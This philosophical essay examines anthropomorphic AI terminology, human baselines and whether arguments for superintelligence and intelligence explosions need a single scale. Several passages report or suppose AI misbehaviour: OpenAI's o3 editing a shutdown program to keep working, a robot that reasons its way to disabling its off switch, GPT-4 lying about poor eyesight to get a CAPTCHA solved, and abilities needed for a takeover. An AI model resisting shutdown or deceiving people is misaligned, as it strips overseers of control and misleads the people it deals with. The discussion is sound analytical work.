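Names can mislead as easily as scores. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised programmers who named parts of their programs UNDERSTAND or GOAL. He called such names "wishful mnemonics" because they described what the programmer hoped the program would do. He suggested renaming UNDERSTAND as G0034 and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that the program understood something. *Truly Part of You*, an essay in the Sequences, repeats his example of a program that stored the fact that happiness is a state of mind. Replacing "state of mind" with G1073 makes it obvious that the program contained very little about happiness.

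*Wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts that Melanie Mitchell listed wishful mnemonics in 2021 as one of four fallacies in thinking about AI. She extended the point to benchmarks. If researchers call a test "reading comprehension" and a program beats the average human score, journalists may report that computers now read better than people, even though the test may require much less than reading a novel or a contract.

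McDermott's exercise also works on statistical results. Researchers named one axis of the four-axis capability index "fluid intelligence". If they called it "axis 1", they could still say which benchmarks depend on it and how well it predicts new scores. To show that it is the same ability as human fluid intelligence, they would need further evidence, such as a test of measurement invariance.

Some human words don't mislead when applied to machines. Hardly anyone assumes that a computer's memory holds personal recollections, because "memory" has acquired a separate technical meaning. In a 2019 article, Henry Shevlin and Marta Halina were more concerned about what they called rich psychological terms, such as "awareness", "agency" and "theory of mind" (the ability to understand what others think). They encouraged AI researchers to work with psychologists on these subjects, but asked them to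 use the terms carefully and consistently. The risk of misunderstanding is greatest when researchers define a term narrowly in a technical paper and readers understand it in the ordinary sense.

Experiments suggest that wording affects how human a system seems more reliably than it affects how much people trust it. In 2024 Nanna Inie and colleagues showed 954 people descriptions of imaginary AI products, some of which used human terms and some of which avoided them. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in human terms, although the effect varied with the product and the kind of wording.

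Later studies let people talk to a system instead of reading about it. In a 2025 experiment by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues with 1,101 people, a chatbot seemed more human when it more often behaved like a person, for example by claiming feelings or expressing sympathy. Later that year, Robin Schimmelpfennig and colleagues reported experiments with 3,500 people in ten countries. Human-like design again made the system seem more human, but its effect on trust varied, and some features that raised trust in Brazil lowered it in Japan. These results support Mitchell's worry that people read human qualities into a system, but not the simpler claim that human wording always makes people trust AI too much.

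### Comparing machines with an idealised human

Machines can also look worse than they are if people overestimate human thought. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021), the philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for combining a human-centred definition of an ability with an inflated view of how well people perform. Comparative psychologists have made the same mistake with animals. In some studies, children sat on a parent's lap and faced a member of their own species, while chimpanzees faced a human stranger through a plastic screen. Sceptics attributed the chimpanzees' worse results to their minds rather than to the test conditions.

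Buckner applies the idea to the complaint that neural networks need far more examples than people do. Human vision takes in about ten to twelve separate images a second, so an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets at least 6,000 views of it, and the brain may replay them many times during sleep. Buckner suggests that tens of thousands of examples would be a fairer count than one.

This only narrows the gap. Thousands of views of one toy are much less varied than photographs of thousands of objects, and the argument doesn't apply to everything people learn. AlphaGo played more than 100 million games against versions of itself, while its human opponent Lee Sedol had played at most 50,000 games by Buckner's estimate. Leading language models learn from trillions of words, while a child hears perhaps 100 million by the early teens. People seem to learn from less data, though a fair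 measurement would have to account for what they inherit through evolution.

A similar double standard affects tests of language. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns that critics may expect near-perfect grammar from a model before crediting it with human-like competence, while ignoring the mistakes people make. The remedy is to test people under the same conditions and report their actual scores. This often lowers the human score, but can raise it if the benchmark's designers set the original baseline with tired or poorly paid volunteers.

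### Whether fear of AI projects human drives

Some critics say that people are anthropomorphizing when they fear that a highly intelligent machine would try to take control. In 2015 the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that stories of such takeovers project "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argued that intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, which is different from wanting something. Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued similarly in 2019 that animals evolved to survive and compete for status, while engineers choose what a machine will pursue, so a machine has no reason to want power unless somebody gives it one.

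This is a good reply to the idea that ambition comes with intelligence. Pinker's opponents accept that idea's failure. Nick Bostrom, for instance, also holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. The argument that he and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed is different:

1. A capable system chooses actions that it predicts will achieve its goal.
2. For most goals, success is more likely if the system keeps running, has more resources and keeps the same goal.
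3. So a capable system will tend to seek these things, unless its goal or design prevents it.
4. This can bring it into conflict with people, even if its goal has nothing to do with them.

Suppose a robot that has to fetch coffee succeeds 90 per cent of the time if it stays on, but there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch it off first. Its overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. Disabling the switch raises this to 90 per cent. A robot that maximises its chance of success will therefore disable the switch, even if it has no pride, fear, wish to dominate or concern for its own survival.

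LeCun answers that engineers would include safeguards in the goal. If disabling the switch carried a penalty equivalent to 20 percentage points, the robot would score only 70 by disabling it, so it would leave the switch alone. Stuart Russell, who uses the coffee example to explain the danger, doubts that designers could foresee every harmful shortcut a very capable system might find. Here they disagree about engineering, and neither needs an analogy with human motives.

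Both sides still depend on such analogies in places. LeCun and Zador assume that human drives come from evolution, so a machine that did not evolve would lack them. But language models learn from human writing, in which people and fictional robots often fight to stay alive, and they could reproduce this behaviour without having evolved. The opposing argument depends on the word "goal", which was one of McDermott's examples. A chess program has a goal in a clear sense, because its programmers wrote down what counts as winning. Nobody writes down a language model's goals this way, and only experiments can show whether it pursues the same goals in different situations.

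Early experiments show how much the description of a model's behavior matters. In 2025 the research group Palisade gave AI models mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. In 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, OpenAI's o3 changed the shutdown program so that it could continue. With the instruction, it did so in 7 of 100. Many people described this as self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were unsure which instruction took priority, and the resistance disappeared in their tests when they made clear in the prompt that the shutdown did.

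A desire to survive should have been harder to remove with one sentence, so this result is evidence against the more human explanation. It is weaker evidence against the argument from useful means, because disabling a switch to finish a task is what that argument predicts. It also partly supports LeCun, because a clear safeguard worked, at least on a simple task with the models of 2025.

### When a human reference is useful

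Researchers still have reason to compare machines with people despite these problems. An employer considering a model for translation needs to know whether it translates as well as the people who do the work now. If the model and the translators work on the same documents and independent readers judge the results, it doesn't matter whether they use the same abilities. Measurement invariance matters when the employer also assumes, for example, that a model that translates contracts well will notice a mistake in a contract, as an experienced translator might.

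Human abilities can also be a starting point for research. Critics of Millière and Rathkopf could argue that human thought is the right standard, because people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and language models learned from what people wrote. Millière and Rathkopf agree that researchers have to start with human abilities, but want them to revise their categories as they learn how models work, until the list of abilities suits machines better than people. Sühr and colleagues likewise call for tests designed for AI from the start. They acknowledge that this is difficult because researchers need a defined population of models to try the tests on, and that population changes every few months.

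The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a further reason to use human terms. He distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. We can use the laws of physics, ask what its designers built it to do, or take what he called the intentional stance, which means treating it as having beliefs and goals and asking what would be rational for it. Nobody can predict a strong chess program's moves from the electricity in its circuits, and even its programmers can rarely predict them from its code. But anyone who knows chess can assume that the program wants to win and knows its queen is under attack, and so predict that it will save the queen.

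Under Dennett's approach, we can test a human description of a machine by whether it helps us predict what the machine will do. Saying that a thermostat wants the room to be warm is harmless but adds nothing, because we can already predict from its design when it will turn on the heating. For a language model that books flights or writes software, a description in terms of goals may predict behaviour that nobody could work out from the model's billions of parameters. Such a description doesn't require the model to have feelings or to work as a brain does.

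Predictions from the intentional stance are least reliable when the system is unlike a person. A person who can explain the rules of chess will almost never move a bishop like a knight, so the intentional stance would lead us to expect the same of a chatbot. But in 2023, popular chatbots could explain the rules correctly but still made illegal moves in the middle of a game. Someone who had watched them play would have predicted these moves better than someone who had only read their explanations.

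## Whether the case for superintelligence needs a single scale

In a 2017 essay published on The Technium, Kevin Kelly comes close to arguing that if minds can't all be ranked on one scale, no machine could be smarter than people and warnings about superintelligence have no clear meaning. He calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept and superhuman AI a myth. But he also says he could be wrong, puts the chance of a "singularity" above zero, and supports work on giving AI human values.

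### Kelly's argument

Kelly's reasoning about intelligence runs roughly as follows.

1. Intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and long-term memory, and each varies on its own scale.
2. Different minds combine these abilities differently. A squirrel can remember for years where it put thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but it is far worse than people at most other things.
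3. Nobody can build a mind that is best at everything, because improving one ability costs something in another.
4. Every ability has a limit, and people might already be near it.
5. So no single machine will outdo people at everything they do, and it is meaningless to call a machine "smarter than humans".

Steps 1 and 2 show only that some pairs of minds have no natural order, but the claim about meaning requires that no pair has one. Kelly's prediction also undermines that claim. Anyone who understands the prediction can picture a machine that would prove it wrong, and could fairly describe that machine as "smarter than humans". Kelly seems to need such comparisons himself, since his list of possible minds includes one "capable of creating a greater mind".

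He supports step 3 by arguing that people don't have general-purpose minds. Human thought evolved to keep one species alive on one planet, so he thinks it covers only a small part of the space of possible minds. He expects an all-purpose machine to do many jobs but none of them very well, like a Swiss army knife. Even if he is right, a machine could be superintelligent without being perfectly general, because it would only have to do better than people, who on his account are specialists too.

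### Comparing things with many dimensions

In *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* (Princeton CITP), the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten replied to Kelly with an example from baseball. A centre fielder has to run, throw, judge pitches, and hit with accuracy and power. Every professional centre fielder is far better than Felten at all of these, so he can call them better players without deciding how much each skill counts. If machine intelligence also has many dimensions, he expects machines to overtake people gradually, in one kind of thinking after another.

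A reader commenting on Felten's essay objects that people know which skills make a good centre fielder but have no such list for intelligence. The lack of a list is not a serious problem if a machine is ahead on every list anyone proposes. It is a serious problem if the machine is ahead on most abilities and behind on a few, because critics and defenders can then argue about whether those few belong on the list.

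Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, argues that a machine could be a threat without being better at everything. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees. Russell calls this "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees, which survive only because people allow it. (Other experiments suggest that people do as well on the same memory task with practice, but the argument works equally well with Kelly's squirrels.) Russell accepts that some comparisons have no answer, such as whether AlphaGo is more intelligent than Google's search engine.

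Critics can ask what "smarter" means here. In a review excerpted by Book Marks, the ethicist David Leslie called the account of intelligence in Russell's book "dizzyingly inconsistent". If "smarter" only means that humans get their way when their interests conflict with chimpanzees', then it describes power, which also depends on numbers, tools and cooperation. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, another reply to Kelly, points out that no individual starting from scratch could have achieved humanity's most impressive feats. The chimpanzee example shows that one species can control another without being better at everything, but it doesn't show that a single mental quantity explains that control.

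Physical fitness also has many dimensions, including strength, speed, endurance and flexibility. Nobody can say exactly how fit a marathon runner is compared with a weightlifter, but both are fitter than most people who get out of breath on the stairs. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), which sides with Russell, recommends a parody called *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*. One of the parody's mock arguments is that a machine could never be larger than a person, because "larger" might refer to height, weight or volume.

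The analogy with fitness works best for comparisons between people, whose bodies have the same parts. A car is faster than any runner but can't climb a ladder, so it would be odd to ask which is fitter. Kelly similarly points out that machines can run faster, lift more and cut more precisely than people, yet no one machine beats an average person at every physical task. This supports his prediction about single machines but offers little reassurance, because machines replaced a great deal of human muscle power without any one of them being "fitter than humans".

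### What Bostrom and Good need

Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest. This definition is close to a claim of dominance, and it needs no total score because it compares a machine with people one domain at a time. It does need a way to tell whether the machine is far enough ahead in each domain to count as "greatly" exceeding people. In chess, beating the best players in nearly every game would be enough.

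The definition also needs a list of domains, because "virtually all" refers to a share of them. Suppose a machine is far ahead of people in 19 of 20 domains, or 95 per cent, and behind in the other. If someone divides the weak domain into ten, the machine leads in only 19 of 29, or 66 per cent. The phrase "of interest" gives people some freedom to reject a list like that, but it also makes the definition depend on what they care about.

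Some of Bostrom's other claims assume more about how intelligence can be measured. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote his statement that AI in 2014 was far below people "on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability". This compares overall levels, but it only requires the reasonable metrics to agree that AI was far below people, even if no single metric is the correct one. His idea of a machine that matches all of humanity combined is harder to state without a scale, because it requires a way to add up the intelligence of billions of people.

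I. J. Good's argument of 1965 needs less than his own definition suggests. His machine surpasses people in all intellectual activities, but the argument uses only one of them, the design of machines:

1. People will build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines.
2. A machine that is better at design can design a machine that is better still.
3. Each machine does so.
4. So machines will keep getting better at design, without further human help.

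An earlier version of the argument covers only machine design. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once a machine was "good enough", people could use it to design a better one. Such a machine might be bad at telling jokes or comforting a friend.

Designing AI may not be a single ability either, since it includes inventing methods, writing programs and planning experiments. But comparing how well two systems design AI is a much smaller problem than ranking all minds. Engineers could let each system build a successor with the same computing power and test both successors on the same design tasks.

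### Which explosions need a quantity

Good's four steps lead to steady improvement, but not necessarily to an explosion. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives the example of a first improvement of 10 per cent, followed by one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine is better than the last, but none is more than about 21 per cent above the starting point. If every improvement were 10 per cent, the 49th machine would be more than 100 times as good as the starting point. Ranking the machines can't distinguish these two cases, so anyone who predicts an explosion needs a quantity of some kind.

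Some versions of the argument treat intelligence itself as the quantity that grows. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad describes the hypothesis as the claim that AI will quickly become "orders of magnitude more intelligent" than the average person. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so this claim needs a ratio scale. Thorstad rejects the hypothesis because he finds too little support for its assumptions about growth.

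In the first version of his argument, Chalmers distinguishes AI, which is at the human level, AI+, which is more intelligent than any person, and AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of technology, objected that telling these levels apart requires a quantitative measure of intelligence. He is right about AI++, because its definition compares two distances, but identifying AI+ only requires ranking AIs and people by intelligence.

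Chalmers also offers a version without intelligence. He replaces it with a capacity G that helps a system build others with more of G, such as programming ability, and a capacity H that people care about, such as the ability to do science. The argument then has two premises:

1. People can build a system with more G than they have, and any increase in G raises the level of G that a system can give its successors at least in proportion.
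2. A large enough increase in G brings a system past any given level of H.

If nothing interferes, both capacities then rise far above human levels. If the first system has δ times as much G as people, the nth has at least δⁿ times as much.

This removes intelligence from the argument, which still needs a meaningful unit. "In proportion" makes sense only if ratios of programming ability mean something. If three systems score 100, 110 and 121, each score is 10 per cent above the last. On a logarithmic scale the scores are 2.00, 2.04 and 2.08, which rise by equal steps but shrinking percentages. Chalmers sees the problem and limits the argument to measures that roughly match our intuitions.

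Kelly's point that abilities are separate is a better objection to the second premise. A system could become excellent at programming without getting better at chemistry or diplomacy. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle, and he warns that correlations found among people may not hold among machines. But he adds that it is enough for G to bring the ability to create systems with H. For example, a program with no ability in chemistry might still be able to build another program that has it.

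Other versions of the argument use quantities with clear units. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed what Chalmers calls a speed explosion. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and machines then take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. Mathematically, the speed becomes infinite after four years, though physical limits would stop the process before then. Stating or testing this argument doesn't require a measure of intelligence.

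Research output per unit of time is a more useful substitute. Engineers could measure how much computing power it takes to train a model to a fixed standard, and count each halving as one unit of progress. Suppose that the first halving takes 12 months and that each halving makes AI researchers 1.5 times as productive. What happens next depends on how much harder the work becomes:

| Work needed for each halving, compared with the last | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
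|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as much | 12 months | 10.4 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| 2 times as much | 12 months | 16.0 | 21.3 | 28.4 |

The machines improve in both rows, but progress accelerates in the top row and slows in the bottom one. This measure would also reflect the delays Kelly expects from experiments, because a laboratory that must wait for results produces less per month.

Kelly once asked Ray Kurzweil for evidence that intelligence was growing exponentially. Kurzweil answered that each new level of ability takes exponentially more computation and complexity. Kelly took this as almost the opposite of an explosion, since the effort grows exponentially while the results rise one level at a time. In the example, the work grows exponentially in both rows, but progress accelerates only if productivity grows faster than the work.

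Kelly wrote in 2017 that there was "zero evidence" of exponential growth in intelligence, by any measure. METR's time horizons have since grown exponentially, but they measure hours of human work, not intelligence.

### Trade-offs and limits

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel defends Kelly on The Intrinsic Perspective with a broad "no free lunch" principle, which he distinguishes from the theorems of that name. He asks readers to imagine an organism that is fitter than every other in every environment. It would have to withstand more heat than bacteria at deep-sea vents, multiply faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel thinks that evolution could never produce such an organism and that superintelligence is impossible for the same reason, because specialists will always beat a generalist at their own tasks.

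Hoel's organism has to beat every specialist, while a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense has to beat only people. A reader commented under the essay that people are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, and that no-free-lunch theorems do not prevent this. Trade-offs become unavoidable only at the boundary of what is possible. Suppose two abilities draw on the same resources, so that a system's scores on them can't add up to more than 20. A machine with scores of 12 and 8 can improve one only by giving up some of the other, but it still beats a person with 5 and 5 at both.

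*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* gives reasons to think people are well inside that boundary. Brains have to run on little energy and fit through the birth canal, and nerve cells much smaller than ours would misfire at random. Evolution also selected brains for survival and social life, not for science. Machines have other limits, such as electricity and cooling, but these need not stop them at the human level. A machine might also switch between ways of thinking to suit the task, which would make some trade-offs temporary.

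The same essay argues that people who are strong in one mental ability tend to be strong in others, which would be surprising if abilities had to compete. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because abilities could compete within each brain and still correlate across people. Similarly, richer families tend to have both bigger houses and better cars, although every family has to divide its budget between them.

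Kelly is right in step 4 that intelligence may be finite. No agent can score above 1 on Legg and Hutter's formula, so if people scored 0.2, nothing could be more than five times as intelligent. Hutter (2012), in *Can intelligence explode?*, discusses what an explosion of intelligence could mean. But a limit need not be close to human intelligence. Speed has a limit too, the speed of light, yet aircraft are much faster than runners. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the maximum. Machines now play chess and Go much better than the best human players, who were therefore not near the maximum in those games.

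### Savant systems

Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, accepts that superintelligence is possible but rejects the usual account of how it would arrive, in which AI first becomes AGI and then improves itself. Schneider uses "strict AGI" for a system whose abilities match those of a normal person, and doubts that anyone will build one. Chatbots can already write ten pages in seconds, and developers have no reason to remove such abilities just to meet that definition.

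She calls today's chatbots savant systems, because they combine extreme abilities with deficits that most adults do not have. The chatbots invent facts, tend to agree with the user and sometimes behave erratically. Her broader term "hyperintelligence" covers both savant systems and superintelligence. She also considers chatbots general, because they combine information from different subjects and senses and respond flexibly to new situations. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* similarly says it is hard to see how current AI is not already general. On this view, Kelly was wrong to predict that AI would not be general, at least in the everyday sense of the word.

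A savant system could become superintelligent without ever having a human-like profile of abilities. Suppose people score 50 on each of ten abilities, while a system scores 95 on seven of them and 10 on the other three. If its developers raise the three low scores to 60, it outscores people on all ten. Schneider therefore warns that anyone who waits for a human-like stage could miss what is already happening. Felten's account of machines that overtake people in one dimension after another also fits this path.

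Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree with Schneider about the path but doubt that it leads to superintelligence. They expect people to keep some advantages as long as AI is built differently from people, and they cite manual dexterity and the reliable interpretation of everyday scenes as examples of what is hard for AI. Their prediction is compatible with Bostrom's definition if few advantages remain, because "virtually all" allows exceptions.

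The AI systems of 2026 are uneven, as Schneider describes. In the four-axis analysis, the best models probably lead every human group in scientific knowledge but trail experts in fluid intelligence. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues found that models improved faster on algebra presented in words than in pictures. These results are evidence against a human-like stage, but such gaps can shrink quickly, as the leading systems' progress on ARC-AGI-3 between March and September showed.

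That progress is some evidence against permanent human advantages. But developers work hardest on weaknesses that a well-known benchmark exposes, so unmeasured weaknesses may last longer. Hoel has partly changed his mind. In a later note, he grants that single systems now do well at many tasks, and he expects human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime, though still not superintelligence.

### Judging danger without a ranking

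People who believe in a single scale have reason to watch for the moment when AI reaches the human level. If Schneider is right, we may never be able to see that moment, and a system could be dangerous long before AI reaches it, or even if AI never does. Kelly compares superhuman AI to an asteroid strike, and thinks we should make some preparations for it but not base other policies on it. But his argument is about a machine that beats people at everything, so it is no reason to worry less about a machine that is far better than people at one dangerous thing.

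Russell mentions AI researchers who argue that superhuman AI is nothing to worry about because calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and never took over the world. The example shows only that superhuman arithmetic is harmless. An equally narrow program that found flaws in the software of hospitals and power stations could do enormous damage, and a virus can kill millions of people without any intelligence at all.

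Taking control from people would probably require several abilities, such as planning, persuasion and breaking into computers. A serious weakness in one could make the plan fail, so uneven abilities might offer some protection, although a system can get help with what it does badly. Schneider recounts that GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, by claiming to have poor eyesight. The model did this in a safety test, with a good deal of assistance from researchers. Schneider also worries that AI services from different companies could combine into larger systems that nobody designed or understands. A safety test of one model working alone would miss both kinds of help.
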